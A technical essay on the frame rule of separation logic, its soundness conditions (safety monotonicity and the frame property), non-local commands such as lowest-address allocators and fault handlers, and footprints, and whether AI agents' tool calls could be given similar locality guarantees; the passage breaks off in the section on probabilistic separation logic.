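# Locality of action and the frame rule: do AI agents' actions have footprints?

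## The frame problem and the frame rule

The frame rule is an inference rule in separation logic, a formal system for proving that programs do what their authors intend. A programmer can use it to prove something about the small part of memory that a piece of code works on, and then extend the result to a memory of any size, because the code leaves the rest unchanged. Computer scientists developed the rule around 2000 and named it after the frame problem, an older puzzle in artificial intelligence about how to say what an action leaves unchanged without listing it all.

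AI systems built on language models now edit files, send messages and operate machines. For memory, the frame rule guarantees that an action that works in a small, well-understood setting will also work in a larger one without disturbing anything else there. Anyone who deploys an AI system would like the same assurance about its actions, but it is far from obvious that they have the property that makes the rule valid.

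### What an action leaves alone

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes posed the frame problem in 1969. They wanted a machine to derive the results of actions by logical proof, and one of their test cases was a person who looks up a telephone number and dials it. They could not prove that the person ends up in conversation, because their premises did not rule out that looking in the phone book makes the person's telephone disappear. They had to add a premise that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

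Logicians call such a premise a frame axiom. A realistic description needs many of them because most actions leave most things unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains that with M actions and N properties, the designer has to write almost M × N frame axioms. A hundred actions and a thousand properties therefore require nearly a hundred thousand axioms, each stating that a particular action leaves a particular property unchanged.

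The obvious remedy is to presume that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. Researchers call this the common sense law of inertia. The law has exceptions that nobody can list in advance. For example, moving an object does not change its colour, unless it is moved into a pot of paint. Classical logic cannot express such a law, because adding a premise never cancels an earlier conclusion. AI researchers therefore built logics in which conclusions can be withdrawn, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges the technical problem more or less solved. The wider problem is how to identify everything an action changes. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard should update its record of where the cup is. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the spoon has moved too, and it is hard to see how the robot could know that it has considered every such side effect.

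### The same trouble in proofs about programs

Also in 1969, Tony Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* introduced the notation that most program proofs still use. In its modern form, a Hoare triple is written {P} C {Q} and means that if P holds before the command C runs, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. Hoare's rules worked well for simple variables, but he listed pointers among the features that "present real difficulty". A pointer is a value used as a memory address. When two pointers hold the same address, which is called aliasing, a change made through one also changes what the program finds through the other.

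John Reynolds's *Separation Logic* (2002) shows how quickly this becomes unmanageable, even in a program of a few lines that reverses a list in place. Halfway through, the program has two lists, the part still to be reversed and the part already done, and it goes wrong if they share any memory. The proof must therefore state that no cell is reachable from both. To prove that the program leaves some unrelated third list unchanged, the proof needs another clause, again a frame axiom, stating that the third list shares no memory with either of the first two.

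Separation logic deals with it by changing what "and" means. Reynolds divides a program's state into a store, which gives the values of the variables, and a heap, the part of memory that the program reaches by address. A heap is a finite map from addresses to values. The assertion x ↦ 3 describes a heap of exactly one cell, at address x, containing 3. The separating conjunction P * R (read "P and separately R") is true of a heap if the heap can be split into two parts with no address in common, where P is true of one part and R of the other. So x ↦ 3 * x ↦ 3 is always false, because a single cell cannot be in both parts. With this connective, the proof about list reversal can put * between the three lists instead of using clauses about sharing.

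The frame rule is then:

> From {P} C {Q}, infer {P * R} C {Q * R}, provided C assigns no variable that R mentions.

R describes the frame, the extra state that the rule guarantees C leaves unchanged. The proviso is needed because * splits the heap but not the variables. If R is the assertion y = 5 and C sets the variable y to 6, R becomes false even though C has touched no cell in the frame.

An earlier rule had the same form as the frame rule, but with an ordinary "and" in place of *. Reynolds gives a two-line case where it fails. The command [x] := 4 writes 4 into the cell at address x. Suppose the cell at address y contains 3. The command does not assign to the variable y, so the older rule lets one conclude that y's cell still contains 3 afterwards. This is false if x and y are the same address. The frame rule avoids this error because its precondition, x ↦ − * y ↦ 3 (the dash stands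 for any value), requires x and y to be the addresses of two different cells. A prover using the frame rule must show that the parts were separate to begin with, but does not have to list everything that stays unchanged.

A triple in separation logic is also stronger than one of Hoare's. {P} C {Q} holds only if C does not fault when it starts in a state satisfying P. A command faults when it touches memory it does not have, so P has to cover every existing cell that C will use. Peter O'Hearn, who proposed the frame rule, used the term "footprint" for these cells together with the variables that C uses. *Local Reasoning about Programs that Alter Data Structures* (O'Hearn, Reynolds and Yang, 2001) presented the underlying idea that a proof should need to consider only the cells the program accesses, and "the value of any other cell will automatically remain unchanged." The proof that this is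 true for ordinary memory commands depends on how those commands behave, not on the logic.

### CopyTree

Hongseok Yang and O'Hearn, in *A Semantic Basis for Local Reasoning* (2002), illustrate the need for the rule with a procedure called CopyTree. It takes the address i of a tree in memory and produces a second tree, at j, with the same contents. Its specification is short:

> {tree τ(i)} CopyTree(i; j) {tree τ(i) * tree τ(j)}

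Here τ stands for the contents, and tree τ(i) is true of a heap that holds the cells of that tree and nothing else. The specification describes one tree before the call and two separate trees after it, but not the rest of memory. Anyone who calls CopyTree within a larger program has other data in memory and needs to know that it is still intact.

The first caller with this need is CopyTree itself. In Reynolds's code, if i is a bare value, the procedure returns it. Otherwise i is the address of a pair of cells that lead to a left and a right subtree. The procedure calls itself to copy the left subtree, then the right, and makes a new pair that leads to the two copies. Take the tree ((3·4)·(5·6)). The first inner call copies (3·4), and its specification covers only (3·4). The procedure copies (5·6) next, so it needs to know that the first call left (5·6) unchanged. If R describes the root pair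 and (5·6), the frame rule guarantees that both are unchanged. For the second call, R describes the root pair, the original (3·4) and its new copy. O'Hearn (2019), in a later article also called *Separation Logic*, makes the same point about a procedure that deletes a tree. Without the frame rule, one could not verify that procedure unless its specification also stated what does not change.

The example also shows where the rule stops helping. Suppose the left subtree is ((3·4)·(5·6)) and the right subtree is the same (5·6), stored once and reached by two routes. CopyTree still works on this structure, but the right subtree is no longer separate from the left, so it cannot serve as the frame while the procedure copies the left. Reynolds points out that a specification stating only that the left subtree still represents the same contents afterwards would allow a procedure that rearranged the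 shared cells and spoiled the right subtree. To rule that out, the specification must again say what stays the same, so he strengthens it to require that every property the existing heap had before the call still holds after it.

O'Hearn reports that the frame rule's name is a homage to the frame problem in AI. The law of inertia is an assumption that a reasoner makes in the absence of contrary evidence and may have to give up, whereas the frame rule is a theorem about a class of commands and has no exceptions where its conditions hold. Yang and O'Hearn did not claim that the assumptions behind the rule hold for reasoning about action in general, and they ended their paper by proposing that someone try the idea of local action in an AI setting. Researchers in AI planning have studied a related class of actions, those that change facts only about the objects they name. Yang and O'Hearn's proposal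 is still worth pursuing for the agents in use today.

### Agents, and three things to keep apart

A tool-using agent is a language model that acts by calling programs, services or machines. The model makes a call, receives the result, and repeats until it has finished the task. According to *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), the model's reasoning has external effects only through these calls, so a single tool call is a natural counterpart to the command C.

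Some designers already want to use the frame rule this way. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) sketches a scheme in which each action comes with a certificate naming only the resources it reads and writes, and frame rules let the certificate stand in a larger context. So far, only the plain Hoare-style core has been checked by machine. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) goes further and gives every agent role a declared footprint. The agent receives only that slice of the state, and a tool call that reads a field outside the slice violates the conditions of the model. Both designs apply only to the modeled state, so they can't establish what a call does to anything outside it.

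To ask whether an agent's actions have footprints, we have to distinguish what an action is permitted to touch, what it touches directly, and what changes because of it. Security researchers Mark Miller and Jonathan Shapiro drew part of this distinction in *Paradigm Regained* (2003). They use "permission" for what a program may do to objects it can access directly, and "authority" for the effects it may cause directly or through permitted dealings with other programs. If Alice may read a password file and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies, Bob has authority to read the file without permission to do so.

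Their example of a file copy shows that a program can have permission to open far more files than it uses. On a Unix system, the command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" copies one file onto another. The cp program receives the two names as text and has to look up the files itself, so it runs with permission to open any file its user can open, though it opens only two. The command "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt" has the same result, but the system opens the two files first and hands them to the cat program. The program needs access to nothing else, although on ordinary systems it still gets all of its user's permissions.

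Now suppose that bar.txt is the home page of a website. In a 2026 mailing-list discussion that Nicol started under the title *Permity*, the computer scientist Alan Karp described a page file that only the administrator and the web server have permission to read. Every visitor still sees its contents, because the server reads the file and sends it out. So copying onto bar.txt touches two files and changes what visitors see. Confining cat to its two files is sound practice, but it would not prevent that change. Karp adds that one's authority changes whenever the service one calls changes its behaviour, even if one's permissions stay the same, so an agent's designer cannot keep its effects constant just by fixing its permissions.

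The causal reach of an action is everything it changes, directly or through later events. Miller and Shapiro's similar notion of authority covers what a program could bring about under the overt rules of the system, whereas reach covers what one particular action does bring about by any route, including the side channels they set aside.

For a command on a heap, the distinction between touch and reach hardly matters. In the model, a memory cell keeps its value until some command writes to it, so when C finishes, the only cells that differ are those C wrote, allocated or freed. If another command later reads one of them and acts on it, that is a separate step with its own triple. By contrast, a file written by a tool call may set off a backup, an alert or another agent before the call returns, and the caller may not know about any of them.

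For an agent, the frame rule's condition has two parts. A call that runs without error when only a small part of the world is present must still do so when more is present, and it must leave the added part unchanged. Whether a call meets these conditions depends on what counts as the state and how the state is divided into parts. Addresses determine this for a heap, but someone has to choose it for an agent.

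## Commands on computer memory: why the frame rule is sound

For a heap, one can check the frame rule's condition command by command, because addresses already fix the parts. Write {10:5} for a heap with one cell, at address 10, containing 5. The command [10] := 6 turns this heap into {10:6}. If there is also a cell at address 11 containing 7, the same command turns {10:5, 11:7} into {10:6, 11:7}. The frame rule lets a prover predict the larger case from the smaller one. From

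> {10 ↦ 5} [10] := 6 {10 ↦ 6}

it gives

> {10 ↦ 5 * 11 ↦ 7} [10] := 6 {10 ↦ 6 * 11 ↦ 7}.

The step is correct here, but whether it holds for every command depends on how commands behave when the heap grows and on how strictly the definition of a triple rules out faults.

### Faults

Separation logic counts a triple as false if C can fault when it has only the memory that P describes. This reading, called fault-avoiding, does not require C to finish, so a command that loops forever without faulting satisfies the triple whatever Q is. If a command can run in several ways from the same state, a single faulting run makes the triple false. Calcagno, O'Hearn and Yang (2007), in *Local Action and Abstract Separation Logic*, sum this up as "fault trumps".

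Take the triple {x ↦ 5} C {x ↦ 6}, where C is a program made of ordinary memory commands. The precondition describes a heap with exactly one cell. If C read, wrote or freed any other existing cell, it would fault in this heap, where that cell is missing, and the triple would be false on this reading. Therefore, if the triple is true, C changes no other existing cell, even though the triple mentions none. C may allocate new cells, but it has to free them before it finishes, because the postcondition also describes a heap with exactly one cell.

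Without fault avoidance, the frame rule would be unsound even for a simple write. Zilberstein, Saliling and Silva (2023), in *Outcome Separation Logic*, illustrate this with {true} [x] := 1 {true}, which Hoare's logic would accept because "true" holds of every state. If separation logic accepted it too, we could use the frame rule to add x ↦ 2 to both sides and derive that a cell containing 2 still contains 2 after the program writes 1 into it. Fault avoidance rules out the original triple because "true" also holds of heaps with no cell at x, where the command faults.

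*The Meaning of Memory Safety* (2017) points out that, because a proof has to rule out every fault, one cannot prove even a trivial property of a sizeable program without reasoning in detail about its internals. If a logic tolerates errors instead, the ordinary frame rule is no longer sound. The paper's remedy is to rely on a memory-safe programming language, in which a program's operations can only affect memory whose identifiers the program possesses.

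A command can fault in a small heap just because a cell it needs is missing. For example, free(x) faults in the empty heap but succeeds once the heap includes x's cell. *Hyper Separation Logic* (Gospodinov, Müller and Dardinier, 2026) calls such faults domain violation errors and treats them as a by-product of looking at only part of memory. A division by zero, by contrast, also faults in every larger heap. It is harmless for added memory to turn a fault into a success, but the frame rule has to exclude the reverse, where a command works in a small heap and faults in a larger one.

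### Two conditions on a command

In a 2002 paper, Yang and O'Hearn identified two conditions that make the frame rule sound. Let h be a small heap and r the heap added to it, which shares no address with h. The combined heap, h • r, contains the cells of both.

**Safety monotonicity** means that if C cannot fault in h, then C cannot fault in h • r. The **frame property** means that if C cannot fault in h, and C runs in h • r and finishes, then the final heap is h′ • r, where h′ is a heap that C could also have produced from h alone.

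The frame property requires the variables to match too, so C must be able to give them the same final values when it runs in h alone. A command that satisfies both conditions is a local action.

The frame property requires every outcome in the larger heap to correspond to an outcome in the small one. As Calcagno and colleagues put it, the larger run "can be tracked back to the small state". The small heap may still have outcomes that the larger heap lacks.

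Given these conditions, the proof of the frame rule is short. Suppose {P} C {Q} is true, C is a local action, and C assigns to no variable that appears in R. Take any state satisfying P * R.

1. By the definition of *, the heap splits into two separate parts h and r, with P true of h and R true of r.
2. Since the triple is true, C cannot fault in h. By safety monotonicity, C cannot fault in h • r.
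3. Suppose C finishes. By the frame property, the final heap is h′ • r, where C could have produced h′ from h.
4. Since the triple is true, Q holds of h′.
5. R still holds of r, because r has the same cells as before and C has not assigned any variable that R mentions.
6. The final heap therefore splits into a part satisfying Q and a part satisfying R, so Q * R is true.

The proof needs fault avoidance at step 2, because both conditions apply only when C is safe in h. The triple guarantees this safety. Apart from that, the proof uses nothing about what C computes, so it works equally well for a single write and for the whole of CopyTree, provided that the command is local.

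### Write, read, free and allocate

The remaining step is to show that real commands are local. *Concurrent separation logic and operational semantics* (Vafeiadis, 2011) gives a typical definition of the basic commands. In it, writing, reading and freeing fault exactly when the heap has no cell at the address, and allocation never faults.

The command [10] := 6 is safe in h only if h has a cell at address 10. Any larger heap formed by adding a separate heap r to h also has that cell, so the command is safe there too. The cell is in h and not in r, so overwriting it leaves r unchanged. The rest of the final heap is exactly what the command would have produced from h.

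The read command y := [10] is likewise safe in h only if h has a cell at 10. It changes the variable y but no cells. The value of y comes from a cell in h, so it is the same whether or not r is present. Locality restricts what a command may read as well as what it may write. A command that copied something from r into y would leave every cell of r intact but still violate the frame property, because it could not have given y that value when running in h alone.

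In *Footprints in Local Reasoning*, Raza and Gardner (2009) check the command that frees a cell. If h contains the cell, removing it from h • r leaves r joined to what remains of h, as the frame property requires. If h does not contain the cell, the command faults in h, so neither condition applies.

The command x := alloc() adds a cell at some unused address and stores that address in x. It satisfies safety monotonicity because the model has an unlimited supply of addresses, so allocation never faults. It also satisfies the frame property. Suppose it runs in h • r and returns address 42. Then 42 was unused in both h and r, so an allocation in h alone could also have returned 42, and the final heap is r joined to h with its new cell. An outcome that is possible in h may be impossible in h • r. For example, allocation may return 11 in {10:5} but not in {10:5, 11:7}. The frame property allows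 this, but it would not hold for an allocator that always returned the lowest unused address.

Combinations of these commands are local too. Suppose the sequence C₁; C₂ is safe in h. Then C₁ is safe in h, and C₂ is safe in every heap that C₁ can produce from h. When the sequence runs in h • r, C₁ does not fault and leaves some h′ • r, where h′ is one of those heaps. C₂ therefore does not fault either, and it leaves some h″ • r, where h″ is a heap that C₂ can produce from h′. The same argument applies to each iteration of a loop.

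Extra memory might change the result of a test, and so which branch a program takes. Vafeiadis's language avoids this problem because its tests can mention variables but not cells. Calcagno and colleagues allow tests on cells, but such a test faults when the available heap does not determine the result. Under their definition, no program can test whether address 11 is in use and carry on if it is not, because adding a cell to the heap could change the answer from no to yes.

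### A command that zeroes every cell

Calcagno and colleagues also describe a command that is not local. It sets every allocated cell to 0. Call it Z. Z turns {10:5} into {10:0}, so this triple is true:

> {10 ↦ 5} Z {10 ↦ 0}

With 11 ↦ 7 as the frame, the frame rule would yield

> {10 ↦ 5 * 11 ↦ 7} Z {10 ↦ 0 * 11 ↦ 7}

which is false, because Z turns {10:5, 11:7} into {10:0, 11:0}.

Z satisfies safety monotonicity, since it does not fault in any heap. But it violates the frame property, because the final heap does not contain the added part {11:7} unchanged.

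Earlier, the triple {x ↦ 5} C {x ↦ 6} was enough to show that C leaves every other existing cell unchanged. This assumed that a command can reach a cell only through its address and faults if the cell is absent. Z acts on whatever cells are present, so it never faults on a missing cell, and running it without a fault in a one-cell heap doesn't show which cells it would change in a larger one. Testing in small heaps would not expose the problem either, since Z and the harmless command [10] := 0 give identical results in {10:5}. Calcagno and colleagues note that the languages used in separation logic cannot express Z, and that C and Java typically cannot.

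A different invented command, D, violates only safety monotonicity. It does nothing in a heap with at most one cell and faults in any larger heap. The triple {10 ↦ 5} D {10 ↦ 5} is true, but adding 11 ↦ 7 to both sides makes it false, because D now faults. D still has the frame property, because whenever it finishes it has changed nothing.

### Separation algebras

The soundness proof used very little about heaps beyond the fact that two of them can be joined when they do not conflict. Calcagno and colleagues replace heaps with a more general structure called a separation algebra, which is a set of states with an operation • that joins two states and is undefined when they conflict. The order and grouping of the joins do not matter, and joining the empty state u to any state s gives s. The operation is also cancellative, which means that if s • a = s • b then a = b, so removing a known part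 from a state leaves only one possible remainder.

Heaps form a separation algebra, and so do heaps in which every cell carries a share, a fraction greater than 0 and at most 1. Two such heaps that both contain the cell at address 10 can be combined if they agree on its contents and their shares of it add up to at most 1. Typically a command needs the full share to write to a cell but can read it with any share, so several processes can each hold a share of the same cell and read it.

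In this setting a command is a function f. Applied to a state, f gives the set of possible final states, or a special value ⊤ ("top") if the command might fault. The two conditions then reduce to one:

> If s₁ and s₂ can be joined, then f(s₁ • s₂) ⊆ f(s₁) * {s₂}.

The right-hand side is the result of joining s₂ to each outcome of running f in s₁ alone. By convention, ⊤ contains every set, and joining anything to ⊤ gives ⊤.

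If f might fault in s₁, the right-hand side is ⊤ and the condition holds trivially. Otherwise the right-hand side is an ordinary set, and ⊤ is not contained in an ordinary set, so f cannot fault in s₁ • s₂. This is safety monotonicity. Each outcome from s₁ • s₂ must also equal an outcome from s₁ with s₂ attached to it, which is the frame property. The zeroing command fails the condition when s₁ = {10:5} and s₂ = {11:7}, because the left-hand side contains only {10:0, 11:0} and the right-hand side contains only {10:0, 11:7}.

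The same action can be local in one separation algebra and not in another. Raza and Gardner show this with arithmetic. Let the states be integers and let joining be addition. Adding 3 is then local, since (s₁ + s₂) + 3 equals (s₁ + 3) + s₂. Doubling is not, since 2(s₁ + s₂) is not in general 2s₁ + s₂. If joining is multiplication, doubling becomes local and adding 3 does not. (Raza and Gardner use all the integers for this second case. Zero actually has to be left out, because 0 × 2 = 0 × 3 and cancellation fails.)

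Calcagno and colleagues give a more practical example using Petri nets, diagrams in which transitions move tokens between places. Suppose each place holds at most one token, and a transition moves a token from place a to place b, which must be empty. One could describe a state as the set of places that have tokens, and join two states when their sets do not overlap. In the state {a}, the transition works and produces {b}. But joining {a} to {b} gives the state {a, b}, where the token at b blocks the transition. If a blocked transition counts as a fault, safety monotonicity fails.

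We can instead describe a state as a record that marks each place it covers as full or empty. The transition then needs a record in which a is full and b is empty. A token at b cannot be joined to this state, because the two entries for b would conflict. With these records, the transition is local. It depends on b being empty, so the small state has to include that fact, which it cannot do if empty places are left out of the description.

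Locality also supports reasoning about commands that run at the same time. The concurrency rule lets a prover infer {P₁ * P₂} C₁ ‖ C₂ {Q₁ * Q₂} from {P₁} C₁ {Q₁} and {P₂} C₂ {Q₂}, where ‖ means that the two commands run in parallel. Calcagno and colleagues prove this rule sound for every separation algebra, requiring only that the basic commands be local. A program proved this way is also free of races, in which two processes use the same resource at once. What counts as a race depends on the algebra. Two processes that only read the same cell are racing in the plain heap model but not in a model with shares.

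### Why locality is necessary

Calcagno and colleagues report that the frame rule is sound for a command if and only if the command satisfies both locality conditions. Stewart and Appel rely on this equivalence in *Local Actions for a Curry-style Operational Semantics* (2011), where they build a separation logic for Cminor, an intermediate language of a formally verified C compiler.

Locality is necessary for the frame rule to be sound. Suppose the rule never turns a true triple about C into a false one. Take any state s₁ in which C is safe. Let P be true of s₁ only, and let Q be true of exactly the states that C can produce from s₁. Then {P} C {Q} is true by construction. Now take any s₂ that can be joined to s₁, and let R be true of s₂ only. By assumption, {P * R} C {Q * R} is also true. So C meets both conditions for locality, since it does not fault in s₁ • s₂ and each of its outcomes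 there is an outcome from s₁ with s₂ attached. The argument assumes that P, Q and R may describe any set of states, as they may in Calcagno and colleagues' setting.

So no weaker property of commands would be enough for the general rule, because for any action that lacks one of the conditions, there is a true triple and a frame from which the rule derives a false result. Some frames do remain true. For example, the zeroing command leaves 11 ↦ 0 true because the cell already contains 0. A non-local action may leave the part of the world that someone cares about unchanged, but this has to be shown for that particular action and part.

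Another way to make the frame rule sound is to change what a triple means. Vafeiadis counts a triple as true only if C behaves correctly whatever separate heap is added, and leaves that heap alone at every step. The rule then follows almost directly from the definition, without assuming that the language's commands satisfy the two conditions. Gospodinov and colleagues take the same approach for claims that compare several runs of a program, such as the claim that secret inputs do not affect public outputs. Both proofs have been checked by computer in Isabelle/HOL.

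Non-local commands remain just as hard to handle on Vafeiadis's definition. The triple {10 ↦ 5} Z {10 ↦ 0} is false, because Z overwrites the 7 in an added cell 11. No triple about Z is true unless its precondition is impossible to satisfy, since one can always add a cell that does not contain 0. Zilberstein and colleagues say there is "no free lunch" in this approach. The work of showing that a command respects the frame moves from the proof of the frame rule to the proofs of the rules for individual commands.

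### Completeness

Soundness means that the frame rule never leads from a true triple to a false one. A sound rule could still be too weak, so that some specifications would need extra clauses about what stays the same. Yang and O'Hearn's 2002 paper rules this out with a completeness theorem. Suppose we know only that a command is local, that it satisfies {P} C {Q}, and which variables it may assign. Any other triple that must then be true of the command can be derived from {P} C {Q} using the frame rule and a few standard rules, such as the one for weakening a postcondition.

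Suppose a caller knows only that {10 ↦ 5} C {10 ↦ 6} holds and that C is local and assigns no variables. The caller can derive that if C runs in any heap with 5 at address 10 and finishes, that cell will contain 6 and everything else will be unchanged. The caller can derive nothing about a heap with 4 at address 10, because some local commands satisfy the triple but fault on such a heap. For CopyTree, the theorem means that whoever writes the specification never has to add a frame axiom for a caller whose other data is separate from the tree.

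Each basic command has a "small axiom" that mentions at most one cell. Writing turns x ↦ − into x ↦ v, allocation turns an empty heap into one with a single cell, and freeing turns a single cell into an empty heap. O'Hearn acknowledges in his 2019 article that these axioms can look too simple. But he reports a theorem from Yang's doctoral thesis that the small axioms, the frame rule and several other rules are enough to derive every true triple about these commands, so the axioms need to describe only one cell at a time.

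This does not extend to longer programs if one starts from a single small specification. Raza and Gardner discuss a program, x := new(); dispose(x), that allocates a cell and immediately frees it. It is safe in the empty heap and leaves the heap empty. From this specification, the frame rule correctly shows that the program leaves an existing cell at address l unchanged. But the program also guarantees that x ≠ l afterwards, because the allocator could not have returned an address already in use. This does not follow from the specification for the empty heap, since a command that set x to an arbitrary number, possibly l, would satisfy that specification too.

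O'Hearn originally proposed that a program's footprints are the smallest states in which it runs safely, and that specifications for those states would be enough. Yang found cases where they are not. Raza and Gardner therefore define footprints as the states that a complete specification must include. For the allocate-and-free program, these are the empty heap and every one-cell heap, even though the program never reads or writes a cell that existed before it started.

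## Memory allocators, error handlers and other commands that break the rule

Ordinary memory commands are local partly because of how they are modelled. Yang and O'Hearn warned in their 2002 paper that "it is not difficult to find situations where the rule doesn't work", and small changes to ordinary commands are enough to break it. The rule fails for an allocator that always picks the lowest free address, a command that catches memory faults and branches on them, and a command that faults when more than three cells exist. Each depends on something being absent from the heap, and a frame can add it.

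### The lowest free address

Suppose addresses start at 0 and the allocator always returns the lowest free one. Write emp for the assertion that the heap is empty, and ∧ for the ordinary "and". This triple is true:

> {emp} x := alloc() {x = 0 ∧ x ↦ −}

With a cell at address 0 as the frame, the frame rule yields

> {0 ↦ 2} x := alloc() {x = 0 ∧ (x ↦ − * 0 ↦ 2)}.

The postcondition requires two separate cells at address 0, which is impossible. Since a triple only constrains runs that finish, the derived triple holds only if the allocator never finishes, but it does finish and returns 1.

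The allocator violates the frame property even though it did not fault and the cell at 0 still contains 2. It could not have returned 1 if it had started in the empty heap, so its run in the larger heap matches no run in the empty one.

The usual repair, which Yang and O'Hearn adopted, is to let alloc return any free address. In the empty heap, one can then prove only that x is the address of some new cell, and this stays true in every larger heap. A real allocator may still follow a fixed policy. The model allows every outcome that policy can produce, so anything proved for all outcomes in the model also holds for the real allocator. The programmer can no longer prove which address alloc returns, but loses no other proofs.

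This repair works for claims about what every run does, but not for claims that some run does a particular thing, such as crash, which bug-finding tools also need. Zilberstein and colleagues give the example of a claim that some run of alloc from the empty heap returns address 1. If the frame is a cell at y, and y is 1, no run can return 1. They therefore count a triple as true only if it holds for every possible allocator. The claim about address 1 is then false even before adding the frame, because many allocators would return a different address.

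Gospodinov and colleagues object that this means adding an allocator to the definition of the programming language and solves the problem only for allocation. Faults caused by missing cells create a similar problem. This is one reason they build frames into the meaning of a triple, as Vafeiadis did.

### Recording what is free

Raza and Gardner attribute the problem to the heap model, which treats every address missing from a heap as free. If a heap's only cell is at address 42, for example, the allocator may return any address except 42. The set of free addresses depends on the whole of memory, and it changes when someone adds a cell.

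In their alternative model, a cell at 42 carries no information about other addresses. A separate part of the state, the free set, lists every free address in all of memory. A state has at most one free set, which cannot contain the address of any cell in that state. Allocation needs the free set and removes an address from it, while freeing a cell puts its address back. Reading and writing do not need the free set.

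Even the lowest-address allocator is local in this model, because the small state now includes everything the choice depends on. If the free set is {0, 1, 2, …}, the allocator returns 0, and no frame can contain a cell at 0 because that address is already in the free set. If memory has a cell at 0, the free set starts at 1 or higher, and the allocator returns the set's lowest member whatever else is in the frame.

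The Petri net of Calcagno and colleagues needed the same repair. Its transition became local once the state recorded empty places as well as full ones. Each place in the net has its own record, so a transition from a to b and another from c to d need no record in common. But the free set cannot be split. Two commands that allocate memory both need it, so a prover cannot place them on opposite sides of * and reason about them as separate parallel processes.

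The allocator uses the same algorithm in both heap models, and only the division of the state differs. Whether an action is local therefore depends on both the action and how the state is divided. Adding whatever the action depends on to the small state can often restore locality, but this leaves less of the state to serve as a frame.

### Catching a fault

Let T be a command that tries to write 6 into the cell at address 10. If the write succeeds, T sets y to 0. If it faults because the cell is missing, T catches the fault and sets y to 1. In the empty heap T finishes normally, so this triple is true:

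> {emp} T {emp ∧ y = 1}

Adding 10 ↦ 5 as the frame gives

> {10 ↦ 5} T {10 ↦ 5 ∧ y = 1}.

Both parts of the postcondition are false, because the cell now contains 6 and y is 0. T never faults, so it satisfies safety monotonicity, but it violates the frame property.

The frame rule relies on faults to expose any use of a cell outside the small heap. T hides these faults, so a successful run in a small heap no longer shows that T would leave other cells alone. An AI agent that reads an error message and then tries something else behaves similarly.

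Some error handlers don't break the frame rule. A command that catches only divisions by zero behaves the same way whatever the frame contains, because extra memory never prevents that fault. Gospodinov and colleagues put null pointers and failed assertions in the same class. In their logic, a run that faults on a missing cell ends in a state labelled "unknown", rather than "ok" or "error". With more memory, the run might have reached one final state, several or none.

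Using freed memory is a harder case. It is a real error, but in the plain heap model a freed cell disappears, so using it looks the same as using any other cell outside the small heap. The fix is again to record an absence as part of the state. Gospodinov and colleagues keep the cell, mark it as freed with a special value, and never reuse its address. No frame can then contain another cell at that address, so the error persists in every larger heap, and a handler that caught only this error would be local.

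### Running out of room

A command that faults when more than three cells exist violates safety monotonicity, just as D did with its limit of one cell. A more familiar example is alloc on a machine with room for exactly three cells, where it faults if memory is full. The triple {emp} alloc {x ↦ −} is true on this machine, but alloc faults when a frame of three cells is added. The standard model avoids this by having an unlimited supply of addresses.

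Both of the repairs for the lowest-address allocator have counterparts here. C programs usually obtain memory by calling malloc, which returns a null pointer if it cannot provide any. Zilberstein and colleagues model malloc as a command that may return either a new cell or null, even when the heap is empty. Filling the memory then adds no new outcome, so malloc is local. The drawback is that every caller has to handle null, however much memory is free.

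The alternative is to treat free memory as a resource. *Amortised Resource Analysis with Separation Logic* (2011) adds assertions about resources that a program consumes. It builds on an earlier analysis that attaches permission to use some heap space to each element of a data structure. On the three-cell machine, we could require that cells and unused permissions never total more than three, and that each allocation turns one permission into a cell. A frame of three cells could then never be joined to a state that still has a permission, so allocation would be local again.

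Unlike the free set, permissions are easy to divide. If each element of a list has a permission, a program can change the head and use up the head's permission without affecting the tail or its permissions.

### Footprints with untouched cells

A program made entirely of local commands can still have a larger footprint than one would expect. Raza and Gardner's allocate-and-free program, `x := new(); dispose(x)`, is safe in the empty heap, but every one-cell heap is also one of its footprints.

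Raza and Gardner's formal definition of a footprint compares what a program can do in a state s with what it can do in the smaller states inside s. Locality requires that every outcome of running the program in s can also be obtained by running it in any of those smaller states and then adding back the rest of s. The outcomes that meet this requirement for all the smaller states form a set called the local limit. The state s is a footprint if the program, run in s, can produce only some of the outcomes in the local limit. If it can produce all of them, its behaviour in s follows from its behaviour in the smaller states, and s is not a footprint.

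For this program, the only thing that varies is the final value of x:

| Heap | Values of x within the local limit | Values of x the program can produce | Footprint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | No limit, as there is no smaller heap | Any address | Yes |
| A cell at 42 | Any address | Any address except 42 | Yes |
| Cells at 42 and 43 | Any address except 42 and 43 | Any address except 42 and 43 | No |

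So the mere presence of the cell at 42 affects a full description of the program, because it rules out one of the outcomes.

Every complete specification must include the footprints. Raza and Gardner prove that the footprints are also enough for a complete specification, provided that states cannot be divided forever. This condition fails when cells carry fractional shares, because a share can always be divided further. Any share is enough to read a cell, so a specification of a read that covers all shares up to 1 is complete, but so is one that covers only shares up to 1/2, or up to 1/4, and there is no smallest complete specification.

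The allocate-and-free program has odd footprints because it frees the cell. While the new cell exists, the separating conjunction ensures that its address is not 42 if the frame has a cell there. Once the program has freed the new cell, nothing in the small final heap conflicts with a frame at 42, so the frame rule no longer excludes x = 42. In the free-set model, the address goes back into the free set, which cannot contain 42 while the frame has a cell there, so x = 42 remains excluded. The program's footprints are then just its smallest safe states, as O'Hearn originally expected.

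Raza and Gardner show that this holds for every program whose basic commands have a stronger form of locality. This form requires the outcomes in a larger state to be all of the outcomes from the small state with the frame attached, not just some of them. Allocating, reading and writing meet this requirement in both heap models, but freeing meets it only in the model with a free set.

### Random state

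If a program flips coins or draws random numbers, a proof about it has to describe the probabilities of different values. In probabilistic separation logic, P * R means that P and R are both true and the variables in P are statistically independent of those in R, so learning the values of one group gives no information about the other. If x and y are independent fair coin flips, the chance that both are 1 is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

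The frame rule looks the same as before, but it must now guarantee that the frame is independent of the command's results. The command X := Y leaves Y unchanged, but afterwards X and Y are always equal, so they are not independent unless Y has a fixed value.

The original rule, by Barthe, Hsu and Liao, has three side conditions:

- The command must not modify any variable in the frame.
- The precondition must guarantee a value for every variable that the command reads before writing to it.
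- The postcondition may mention only those variables, variables that the command writes before reading, and any others to which the precondition guarantees a value.

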